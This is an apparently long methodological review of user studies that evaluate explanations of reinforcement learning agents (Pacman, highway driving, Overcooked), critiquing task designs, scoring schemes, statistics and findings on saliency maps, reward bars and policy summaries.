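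Guessing can be easy even when there are many options. Atari Pacman has nine actions, but in a corridor Pacman can only go on or turn back, and someone who assumes it will go on may often be right. It therefore helps to measure how well people predict without an explanation. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants predicted a car's next actions from a video, choosing from five options that included "none of the above". They then did the same kind of task with an explanation. The first round provides a baseline, though practice could account for some of any improvement.

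Asking people for their reasons can show whether they used the explanation. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) checked whether participants' reasons for their predictions were consistent with the saliency maps they had seen. However, a reason can be consistent with the map and still be wrong about the agent.

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people which change to the state would make the agent act differently, or what its next intermediate goal is. Questions about intermediate goals suit long tasks better than questions about single moves, but researchers have no objective way to establish an agent's true intermediate goal, so they would have to label the states by hand.

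### Describing the strategy afterwards

In a retrospection task, people watch an agent and then describe its strategy. Huber and colleagues used this task with three Pacman agents. The power pill agent earned reward only for power pills, the regular agent earned the game's usual points, and the fear-ghosts agent also received a large penalty for being caught. For each agent, participants selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. Before the study, two of the researchers had assigned these scores:

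| Agent | Objects that add 1 point | Objects that cost half a point | Objects that cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power pill | Pacman, power pills | None | Normal pills, cherries, normal and blue ghosts |
| Regular | Pacman, blue ghosts | Cherries, normal ghosts, both kinds of pill | None |
| Fear-ghosts | Pacman, normal and blue ghosts | Cherries, both kinds of pill | None |

Participants gain one point for each correct object they select and lose one point for each wrong one. They lose only half a point if the wrong object is related to the agent's reward but the agent did not focus on it. Anyone who selects more than three objects scores zero for that agent.

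For the power pill agent, a participant who selects Pacman, power pills and normal ghosts scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Leaving out the ghosts gives the maximum of 2. Selecting all six objects gives 0, which is better than the −1 for selecting only cherries. Across all three agents, the highest possible total is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and a participant who picks three objects at random each time averages −0.25.

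Selecting Pacman counts as correct for every agent because all three networks relied on Pacman's position. A participant who selects only Pacman each time scores 3 without having noticed any difference between the agents, which is higher than the average of about 2.5 in the study's two best groups. Selecting Pacman and blue ghosts every time scores 4. The scores can still show that one group did better than another, but they are a poor measure of how well anyone told the agents apart. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used a similar task with a limit of two objects and gave everyone the point for Pacman, whether or not they selected it.

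Huber and colleagues also asked 134 participants to describe each agent's strategy in their own words, and collected 402 answers. An independent coder identified 67 ideas, which the researchers combined into 16 groups, such as "eat normal pills" and "avoid ghosts". An answer gained a point for each group that fit the agent's strategy, lost a point for each group that contradicted it, and got no points for correct observations about the strategy's side effects.

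One participant wrote that the agent mainly avoided ghosts while eating normal pills, and that it ate a power pill without going after the ghosts. The coder recorded three ideas: prioritising normal pills, avoiding ghosts and not caring about blue ghosts. This answer scores 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 as a description of the power pill agent, and would score 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 for the regular agent.

Unlike a list of objects, free text can show how people think an agent uses an object. But grouping the answers loses some of that detail. "Eating normal pills" and "prioritising normal pills" belong to the same group, which scores zero for the power pill agent. A participant who wrote that this agent prioritises normal pills would therefore not lose a point, although they would lose one for selecting normal pills in the object task. Only one person coded the answers, so the study doesn't show whether a second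 coder would have classified them the same way.

Coding people's explanations can also reveal how they reason. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants explained how they had predicted an agent's actions. The researchers sorted the explanations by whether participants had imitated earlier examples, inferred the agent's rewards, or had not clearly done either.

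### Identifying priorities and goals

Septon and colleagues asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritised, with "indifferent" as a third option. Random answers would be right a third of the time. However, three of the four driving agents gave no two rewards equal priority, so for these agents a participant who never chose "indifferent" would guess right half the time.

This task is also so close to one of the explanations under test, the reward bars, that participants could almost read the answer off them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. A good result shows that people can interpret the bars, but not that they could predict how the car behaves in heavy traffic. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used a similar task and let participants look at the explanations again while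 answering, so the task did not depend on memory.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. The Pacman agents had four possible goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

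Average accuracy can hide shortcuts in such a task. One explanation listed the rewards the agent expected, and only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards. People could identify this agent from the minus sign alone. They were right 50.5 per cent of the time for this agent but close to chance for the others.

People may also prefer certain answers. With another explanation, which described only the agent's next action, participants chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers (36 per cent). They were right in 46.5 per cent of the cases where survival was the true goal, but they would have been right in 36 per cent of those cases if they had chosen "survive" equally often whatever the agent's goal. About half of the apparent gain over chance therefore reflects a preference for that answer.

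### Choosing the better agent and finding faults

Huber and colleagues measured appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do, with an agent comparison task like Amir and Amir's. People pick the agent that should play for them, which has the advantage of making them decide instead of state an opinion. But someone can choose correctly after seeing one agent get caught, without knowing what either agent is trying to do. With three comparisons, someone who guesses gets 1.5 right on average.

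The correct answer also depends on what counts as better. Huber and colleagues used the average game score, so an agent excellent at collecting power pills could still be the wrong choice. *GANterfactual-RL* asked which agent people would choose for particular goals. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asked people how well agents performed in different regions of the environment and compared their answers with the agents' true performance, which can show whether people know where an agent is weak.

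Fault-finding tasks are the closest to a developer's work. Greydanus and colleagues showed people two Breakout agents, one of which relied on extra dots on the screen, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The same people watched the videos first without saliency maps and then with them. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants likewise assessed a normal and a flawed agent before and after seeing explanations. Neither design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of a second look without a group that looks twice but sees no explanation.

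*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to a control group of 33 and an explanation group of 37, and asked both groups to identify what in the agent's surroundings had caused an undesirable action. Participants already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas a developer often has to find that out first. It is therefore useful to include agents without faults in such tests, which can also show how often people report faults that don't exist.

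### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

Rating scales are the easiest measure to add to a study. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, had participants rate explanations for understandability, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness, precision and trust. Such ratings record what people think of an explanation, and a high trust rating is a good result only if the agent is trustworthy.

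Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. Ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works for its purpose. They may also depend heavily on who takes part and how researchers word the questions, which makes results hard to reproduce. Yet researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it on its intended task or audience. Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to change human behaviour. Because a misleading explanation can also change behaviour, this definition needs a standard of correctness.

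For debugging, they recommend prediction tasks like those above. For teamwork between people and agents, they suggest measuring how much work a team completes, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the task takes. But a team may do well without using the explanations, and response times are noisy. Rachum and colleagues also recommend user studies that compare types of explanation using objective measures of success.

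In a study by Towers and colleagues, when an explanation described only the agent's next action, answers that people marked "very confident" were right 20.8 per cent of the time, which is below chance. When people saw a video of the agent in a similar situation, such answers were right 60.3 per cent of the time. Yet on average, people rated their understanding of the two explanations almost the same, at 3.50 and 3.56 out of 5. Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars improved people's answers, but people were no more satisfied or confident with them than with video summaries.

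These results are also a reason to keep asking for ratings. Without ratings, researchers would not know that people were confident but wrong, and Gyevnar and Towers warn that such people may be worse off than those who received no explanation. Ratings may also indicate whether people would choose to use an explanation.

### What to compare

In a between-subjects study, each person sees one type of explanation. Huber and colleagues and Septon and colleagues used this design with four groups each. In a within-subjects study, each person sees several types, so differences between people matter less, but experience with one explanation can affect answers about the next. Towers and colleagues showed everyone all four explanations in random order. The random order spreads the effect of experience evenly across the explanations, but showing all four left only four questions per person for each.

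Any local explanation requires choosing which states to explain, so Huber and colleagues had no group that saw only local explanations. They added saliency maps either to a policy summary or to randomly chosen clips, and Septon and colleagues did the same with reward bars. Random selection mostly shows what the agent does most often. If an agent spends 90 per cent of its time in uneventful states, five random states will all be uneventful 59 per cent of the time. An explanation may then seem useless because those states contain little to explain. Both teams prepared several random summaries so that one lucky or unlucky selection would not determine the result.

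How well an explanation appears to work depends partly on the comparison group. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, which would show how well people do by guessing or by watching. Boggess and colleagues compared their summaries of robot teams with separate graphs that highlighted each robot's likeliest sequence of tasks. They point out that these sequences may not fit together as a team plan, so the graphs may have misled people. The new summaries may therefore have done better partly because the graphs were a weak alternative.

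Online studies also need ways to detect people who don't pay attention. Septon and colleagues recruited 164 people for each experiment and excluded those who failed an attention question or finished too quickly, which left 127 in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study. Huber and colleagues checked whether participants had played the videos and excluded five people from the retrospection task and 11 from the comparison task. Such exclusions remove noise but can introduce bias. If a confusing explanation makes people rush, excluding them makes the explanation look better than it is. Towers and colleagues tested comprehension at the start but had no later attention checks, and they say they would consider adding some.

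### Reading the statistics

Huber et al. and Septon et al. both used the Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. It compares every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If one group scores 3, 2 and 2 and the other 2, 1 and 0, the first group wins seven of the nine comparisons and ties two, for a count of 8. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the explanation made no difference.

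The effect size is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, here 8/9 − 1/9 = 0.78. In Huber and colleagues' agent comparison task, the policy summary without saliency maps had an effect size of 0.3, so people with the summary did better than people with random clips in 65 per cent of pairs.

Most of these tests were one-sided, checking only whether an explanation helped and not whether it did harm. In the object task, people who saw random clips averaged 1.5 points, and those who also saw saliency maps averaged 0.73. The p-value for an improvement was 0.965. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is weak evidence that the maps made people's answers worse.

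Running many tests on the same people makes chance findings more likely. Huber and colleagues report 17 p-values in their main table. If no explanation had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.003. Of their five significant results, only the benefit of the policy summary in the object task for people who also saw saliency maps would pass. The correction is strict, and chance alone would produce only about one significant result, far fewer than five, but the other four results are weaker and need confirmation.

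### Scores that need no participants

Most papers on explanation report no test with people, although estimates of the share that do vary greatly. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified 128, or 0.7 per cent, that had tested their methods on people. They looked for such tests only in the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Their list left out the common term "user study", so the true share is probably higher. An earlier survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), searched for "user study" and analysed 97 papers with user studies.

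Surveys that examined papers on reinforcement learning individually found higher shares. Suh and colleagues cite a review in which 8 of 25 papers (32 per cent) had user tests, and Towers and colleagues cite one with 16 of 74 (22 per cent). Saulières counted a similar share, 55 of 238 (23 per cent). The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 did not report how many people took part, and others had only two or three experts. Many only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

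Researchers often use scores that a computer can calculate instead. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls this "objective assessment", whereas Gyevnar and Towers use "objective" for measurements of what people do. A common score is fidelity, which measures how often a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent, chooses the same action:

F = (number of states where surrogate and agent choose the same action) / (number of states tested).

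Qian, Guo and Zhao (*ReShap*, 2026) trained decision trees and two kinds of regression model to imitate agents in Atari games and Lunar Lander, and measured their fidelity, the share of states in which a model chooses the same action as the agent. For one Lunar Lander agent, fidelity was 78 per cent for the tree and 73 per cent for logistic regression. But the tree earned only 45.6 per cent of the agent's reward, while logistic regression earned 198.4 per cent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a controller but not for explaining the agent, because a model that earns nearly twice the agent's reward evidently behaves differently.

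High fidelity can also mean very little. One of Qian and colleagues' Pacman agents took the same action in every recorded state, so any surrogate could match it perfectly. Fidelity also doesn't show whether people can use the surrogate. Qian and colleagues calculated fidelity for the full trees but cut the published drawings to three levels to make them legible. The Pacman trees also use numbered features with no known meaning, such as whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Milani and colleagues list relevance to the audience and mental effort as further measures of an explanation, and note that both are hard to quantify.

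Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to use a Pacman tree to work out its action in four states, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale. This tests whether people can follow the tree, which they can do without knowing what its features mean or why the agent acts as it does. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with feature 13, so readers can't retrace the answers.

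This study scored participants' answers against the tree rather than the agent. If people read a tree correctly 90 per cent of the time and the tree matches the agent 80 per cent of the time, they may predict the agent correctly only about 72 per cent of the time. Every participant had the tree, so the study can't show whether it helped. A more direct test would give the tree to only some participants and ask everyone to predict the original agent's actions in new states.

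## Do people understand an agent better with local explanations, a policy summary, or both?

Which explanation works better depends mostly on what people have to do with it. In the main experiments, reward bars helped people judge an agent's priorities, and well-chosen clips helped them pick the better Pacman player. Saliency maps made little measurable difference. Some people did better with two explanations than with one, but in the study with the clearest such result, the group given two explanations also got extra information.

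### Two local explanations at once

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared two local explanations, reward bars and saliency maps, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They invited 124 people from Oregon State University to two-hour laboratory sessions, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants studied an agent that played a simple strategy game. At every decision, the agent attacked one of the four quarters of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score.

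The bars covered six types of reward for each possible attack, so one decision could have 24 bars. For the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measured how much each bar changed. Each bar therefore had five maps.

All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted where the agent would attack before seeing its choice and their group's explanation, so the predictions tested whether they could apply earlier explanations to a new situation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

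People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). To find out which explanation was responsible, the researchers compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), then did the same for saliency maps (p = 0.086). The evidence is stronger for the bars. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to improve significantly on the control group, but they report no test of whether people did better with both than with bars alone.

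People also noticed different things with each explanation. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. All eight people who noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates had also seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. This last difference is weak evidence, because about half of all participants saw maps, and at least ten of the 15 would come from that half by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

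However, no explanation consistently improved people's predictions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one of these decisions, everyone who saw only bars was wrong. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group were right, which left little room for improvement.

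At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At one of these three, people could predict correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Several people in the control group used simple reasoning of this kind, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. One of them complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor". On its own, the ranking is only weak evidence that having both explanations overloaded people. With four groups, chance alone would produce this ranking at about one decision in 12, or about one of the 14.

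The response times are stronger evidence. If, for example, the control group needs two minutes for a decision, and bars and maps each add one minute when shown alone, someone with both should need about four minutes. In the experiment, people with both took longer at every decision than adding the separate delays would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

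The time limit may have made the combination look worse, because people given both had more to read in the same time. The researchers also assigned explanations to whole laboratory sessions instead of individuals, so anything unusual about a session affected everyone in it. They chose the 14 decisions for variety, so even the control group saw a careful selection of the agent's behaviour, and the study can't show how much that selection contributed.

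### Adding saliency maps to a policy summary

Huber and colleagues varied the choice of scenes and the local explanation separately. Their participants saw five clips of each of the three Pacman agents. The clips were either selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or drawn at random, and were shown with or without saliency maps. The published paper reports 133 participants, in groups of 33 or 34, but its count of 402 strategy descriptions corresponds to 134. Participants first played Pacman themselves and had to pass a quiz on the rules.

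| What participants saw | Better agent chosen, out of 3 | Score for selecting important objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.1 | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 2.1 | 2.55 |

Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the better agent significantly more often than people who saw random clips (p = 0.014). The random-clip group may have learned almost nothing about which agent was better, because its 95 per cent confidence interval (1.34 to 1.91 correct choices) included the 1.5 expected from guessing. Among people who saw maps, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was smaller and not significant (p = 0.18). In the object task, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped both with and without maps.

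Saliency maps brought no significant improvement in either task. Among people who saw random clips, the maps came closest to a significant benefit in choosing the better agent (p = 0.062), but people who saw the maps did worse at selecting important objects. The maps may also have helped people describe the agents in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088).

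The better descriptions came mainly from people who wrote that the agents attended to the area around Pacman. The maps show almost exactly this, because the argmax rule concentrates them there, and the researchers had decided in advance to count it as a correct answer. The descriptions therefore show that people could read the maps, but are weaker evidence that they understood what the agents were trying to do. People identified the agents' goals more often with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

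Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. On average, they mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than one of the three justifications they gave for their answers about the three agents' strategies. Some said the highlighting was hard to see. The map changed while the game moved, so viewers had to follow both at once, although they could pause the video.

Some participants in pilot studies also drew the wrong conclusions from the maps. They thought an agent that attended to many areas was good because it seemed to consider more information, but it hadn't yet learned which information was important. Huber and colleagues point out that this problem is less serious with image classifiers. Someone who sees a highlighted dog's ear can guess why the classifier chose "dog", but a highlighted ghost could mean that the agent is fleeing it, hunting it or just keeping track of it.

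The maps may be more useful to people with some background in AI. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, the four who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps chose correctly 2.5 times out of three on average, and the five who saw the clips alone 1.6 times. With groups this small, the difference is only a reason to study experts separately.

### Adding reward bars to a policy summary

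Septon and colleagues repeated this design with reward bars in place of saliency maps. They expected bars to be easier to interpret because each bar has a name, such as "change lane", and a size. The 127 people in the highway study and the 159 in the Pacman study judged which of two rewards each agent prioritised.

Bars significantly improved these judgements in both games, whichever method had selected the scenes. The evidence was stronger in Pacman (p < 0.001 for each comparison) than on the highway (p between 0.014 and 0.018). HIGHLIGHTS clips led to better judgements than random clips in Pacman (p = 0.002), but not on the highway. Among people who had bars, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips did not differ significantly in either game.

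The combination looked more useful when an agent's priorities were close. Fast and Furious, for example, received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged this agent's priorities as follows:

| What participants saw | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
| Random scenes with bars | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
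| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Random clips | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 |

The first two intervals overlap a lot, so these figures don't establish that HIGHLIGHTS added anything to the bars. The researchers also singled out this agent after finding no overall difference, and with several agents to choose from, one is likely to show a gap by chance. Even 0.55 is not much better than the 0.5 that someone would get by guessing without ever answering "indifferent". The results for clips alone are low enough to suggest that the clips misled people. A fast car has to change lanes to overtake, so it can look as if it values lane changes for their own sake.

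The results were also close for the Pacman agent that prioritised blue ghosts. With HIGHLIGHTS scenes, people recognised 31 per cent of the time that it valued blue ghosts more than normal pills if they also saw bars, and 30 per cent of the time if they didn't. With random scenes, the figures were 20 per cent with bars and 12 per cent without. The selection of scenes seems to have mattered more than the bars here, but even the best groups did no better than random guessing among the three answers. The interval published for the 20 per cent result is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the one for the 31 per cent result.

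The overall result is hard to interpret because people with bars saw still images, while everyone else saw video. Comparing them measures the combined effect of adding bars and removing movement. The study would underestimate the benefit of bars if movement helps people, and overestimate it if movement distracts them or makes lane changes look too important. Adding a group with still images and no bars, and another with video and bars, would separate the two effects. The comparison between HIGHLIGHTS and random scenes doesn't have this problem, because it compares video with video and stills with stills.

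The other is that the reward bars display nearly the same information that participants had to work out. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". If the pill bar is the tallest in almost every state, participants can get the same answer from an uneventful corridor scene as from a narrow escape, so it hardly matters how the scenes are selected. The lack of an overall benefit from combining the two methods may therefore be specific to this task. The selection of scenes might matter if participants had to judge which agent plays better, because reward bars answer that question less directly.

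### Adding the outcome of another action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir later combined video with bars. They tested COViz, which shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The program forces that action once and then lets the agent follow its policy for seven more steps. Viewers see both paths in the same clip, with the alternative shown as a red rectangle that separates from the agent's green car.

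The researchers selected scenes in which the two paths ended in states of very different value. The importance of a state s was

I(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|,

where s_p is the state at the end of the real path, s_q the state at the end of the alternative, and V the agent's estimate of future reward. They had also tried the difference between Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS. But in the scenes it selected, the car usually returned to its original course straight after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost the same.

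In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of display for three highway agents, with four scenes per agent. In the second, 49 people saw every type except the plain summary. Participants judged which rewards the agents prioritised, as in Septon and colleagues' work.

| Display | Share correct, first study | Share correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
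| Plain summary | 0.31 | Not tested | 5.40 |
| Outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than each of the other displays in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second study, because everyone saw the combination last, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result. The largest gain was for the agent that received the most reward for driving in the right-most lane. It often had to change lanes to get there, so its actions alone were ambiguous.

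However, the combined group also saw more bars. By the paper's description, it saw the components for both actions, while the group with bars alone saw them only for the chosen action. The extra bars let people compare the two actions, which may account for some or all of the gain. Testing a group with bars for both actions and no video would separate the effect of the extra bars from that of the video.

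It is also unclear how much better than guessing participants did when they saw only one type of explanation. Amitai and colleagues describe a choice between two rewards, for which guessing would give 0.5, yet they call results of 0.42 and 0.45 better than random. That would be correct if participants had a third option, as in the earlier highway study. If they had only two, only participants who saw the combination would have done better than guessing.

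The researchers repeated the study with randomly chosen scenes. When the scenes were informative, all the local explanations were useful and did not differ significantly. When the scenes were uninformative, only the combination did better than chance. This fits the finding from Pacman that a local explanation helps little in a badly chosen state, but it also suggests that combining two explanations can partly make up for a poor choice.

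### Reasons, numbers and graphs

People may need to know what the numbers in reward bars and Q-values refer to. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* by turning values into sentences. They trained a separate predictor for each source of reward alongside the agent. To explain why the agent went up instead of down, their program compares the predictors' values along both paths and produces a sentence, for example that the lower path passes dangerous blue obstacles and going up feels safer.

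The main study had 81 participants, who watched an agent cross a small grid to reach a green square. They predicted whether it would go up or down, then saw the correct answer and an explanation. The first round always proved them wrong, because the program chose the dangerous objects after they had answered. The same objects stayed dangerous in the next two rounds, and the researchers counted how many people predicted both correctly:

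- With the sentences, 18 of 21 people did (85.7 per cent).
- With the average Q-value for each path, 14 of 21 did (66.7 per cent).
- With a heatmap of the agent's highest value at each position, 12 of 19 did (63.2 per cent).
- With no explanation beyond the correct answer, 11 of 20 did (55 per cent).

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences' advantage over plain Q-values was a difference of four people. Any advantage probably arises because a sentence that names the blue obstacles also applies to the next map, while "Up is worth 9.85 and down 9.69" only shows which path the agent prefers on this one. The reasons people gave support this, since 71 per cent of those with sentences used the kind of information the sentences contained, compared with 28 per cent for Q-values and 21 per cent for heatmaps.

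The sentences are less reliable as forecasts. Each predictor calculates its values as if the agent would seek out that one source of reward, the same flaw as in the separate heads described earlier. The predictor for danger therefore measures how easily the agent could reach the danger, even if its policy would keep it well away. In a small grid with one dangerous type of object, this is close enough to a forecast to be useful.

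*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared a local explanation, a global one and the two combined. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. The local explanation gave the expected task reward and expected risk for high-risk states. The global explanation was a policy graph with descriptions in English. The combined version added the local explanation's values to the graph and, where a separate policy handled safety, marked whether an action served the task or safety.

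The study had 270 participants in three groups of 90, who saw a local explanation, a graph, or both. They answered three questions about an attacked agent, first without protection and then with a safety mechanism: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose its action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. For the unprotected agent, 48 per cent of answers were correct with the local explanation, and 60 per cent with the graph alone or with both. For the protected agent, the figures were 69 per cent with the local explanation, 74 per cent with the graph and 77 per cent with both.

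Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most effective, but their results support a narrower conclusion. For unprotected agents, adding local values to the graph made no difference. For protected agents, it led to ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report no significance test. The local explanation alone led to 33 fewer correct answers out of 270 than the graph for unprotected agents. The graph shows where a sequence of actions leads, while the local explanation gives only two values at a risky moment.

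Participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. They could have relied partly on memory to answer the question about success and later to choose the safer agent. The study had no group that saw only the videos, so it can't show how much any of the explanations added.

### Explanations during play

In all these experiments, people studied an agent at their own pace or within generous time limits. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) instead tested explanations while people worked with an agent in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup. One part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as picking up an onion, and another chooses the movements. The explanation announced the subtask at useful moments, such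 as when the person was in the agent's way, and at most once every six seconds.

The 38 participants played four 80-second rounds. Fourteen had no explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them spoken. People with explanations averaged 114 points and people without them 125, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 9.3 points per round with explanations and 4.6 without (p = 0.087).

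Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. But the group with explanations may have improved faster because it started badly. If the scores are averages over the four rounds, these rates mean that this group rose from about 100 points to about 128, while the control group rose from about 118 to 132 and was never overtaken. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects, and most participants played video games regularly, so it doesn't show which interpretation is right.

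The clearest difference was in how strong a bond people felt with the agent. On a seven-point scale, people who heard explanations rated it 3.23, people who read them 4.26 and people without explanations 4.65 (p = 0.003). The explanations accurately described the agent's current choice, but the agent could switch subtasks at the next time step. This disappointed participants who expected it to carry out its announced plan. The written messages probably did less harm because several people didn't notice them at first.

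Local explanations in general are limited because a partner needs to know what the agent will do over the next several seconds, and an accurate account of the current choice doesn't provide that. But a full account of the policy can be too much to use during play. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja's group in which novices did better with short status messages but not with a diagram of the agent's whole decision tree. Experts did worse when they received explanations.

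### People don't always prefer what helps them

Participants in the study of outcome videos gave the plain summary the highest average satisfaction rating, although it led to the fewest correct answers. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, so they don't show that people preferred the summary, but satisfaction was clearly a poor guide to which display was most useful. In the second study, where people could compare the displays, 57 per cent ranked the outcome videos first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing", even though people answered more questions correctly with it than with any other display.

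Ratings also did not reflect the large benefit of bars in the Pacman study by Septon and colleagues. Average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips with bars, and HIGHLIGHTS clips with bars. Only random clips without bars scored lower, at 4.93.

Confidence can be just as misleading. Shefin and colleagues asked participants to identify the safer of two agents. For one safety method, participants chose correctly 77 per cent of the time with the local explanation and 83 per cent with the combination, but the share of confident ratings fell from 59 to 44 per cent. The extra information may have made them more aware of what could go wrong.

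People are sometimes more satisfied with the explanations that help them perform better. In the object task of Huber and colleagues, people with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better and were significantly more satisfied than people with random clips. Participants rated the sentences about dangerous obstacles easier to understand than Q-values (4.38 versus 3.28 out of 5) and predicted more accurately with the sentences. Boggess and colleagues found the same pattern with their written explanations for robots that each have their own policy. People who predicted more accurately with these explanations also rated them higher on every measure of quality, even though the explanations were more complex.

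Feedback may account for some of the difference. In the grid study, people saw the correct answer after each prediction, so they could notice whether the explanation had helped. In the reward-bar studies, people judged an agent's priorities and then rated the explanation without seeing the correct answer. They probably rated how easy the explanation was to follow, and a video alone is easier to follow than one with a chart beside it.

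This makes it hard to compare local and global explanations using studies that rely on ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave local causal models an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.50 for satisfaction, compared with 4.50 and 4.00 for a global causal graph. People evidently liked the local models slightly more, partly because the global graph didn't show how strongly each factor influenced another. Testing whether they also understood the agents better with the local models would require a task with correct answers.

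### Why the results differ

Explanations worked best when they nearly showed people the answer to the question they had been given. Reward bars, which list what the agent expects to gain, helped people rank its priorities. Clips, which show how well an agent plays, helped people choose a better player. A sentence naming the dangerous object helped people predict which way the agent would go around it. In the strategy game, where people had to combine several facts to predict an attack, neither bars nor maps helped reliably. A result from one task is therefore poor evidence about another, even for the same agent and explanation.

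The choice of scenes matters more in some games than in others. Pacman has long uneventful stretches, so random clips can easily miss everything important. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway game allows fewer distinct kinds of behaviour, so there would be less for a summary to show. Their highway participants also saw eight scenes, while their Pacman participants saw only five. Careful selection helps less when there are more scenes, because a longer random selection is less likely to miss every informative moment.

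Saliency maps and bars differ partly in how they are presented. Anderson and colleagues showed maps of whole objects on still images, while Huber and colleagues laid maps of pixels over moving video. Both studies found a similar, not quite significant improvement in people's descriptions. This suggests that movement was not the only obstacle, and that people have trouble inferring what an agent will do from what it attends to.

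Whether a combination overloads people seems to depend more on how much material they see than on how many types of explanation it includes. In the strategy game, people faced up to 24 bars with five maps each, under a time limit, and had to remember what they learned for the next decision. In the study of outcome videos, they saw a short clip and a small chart for each of four scenes and could look at them again while answering. People complained of confusion in both studies, but their answers seemed to suffer only in the strategy game.

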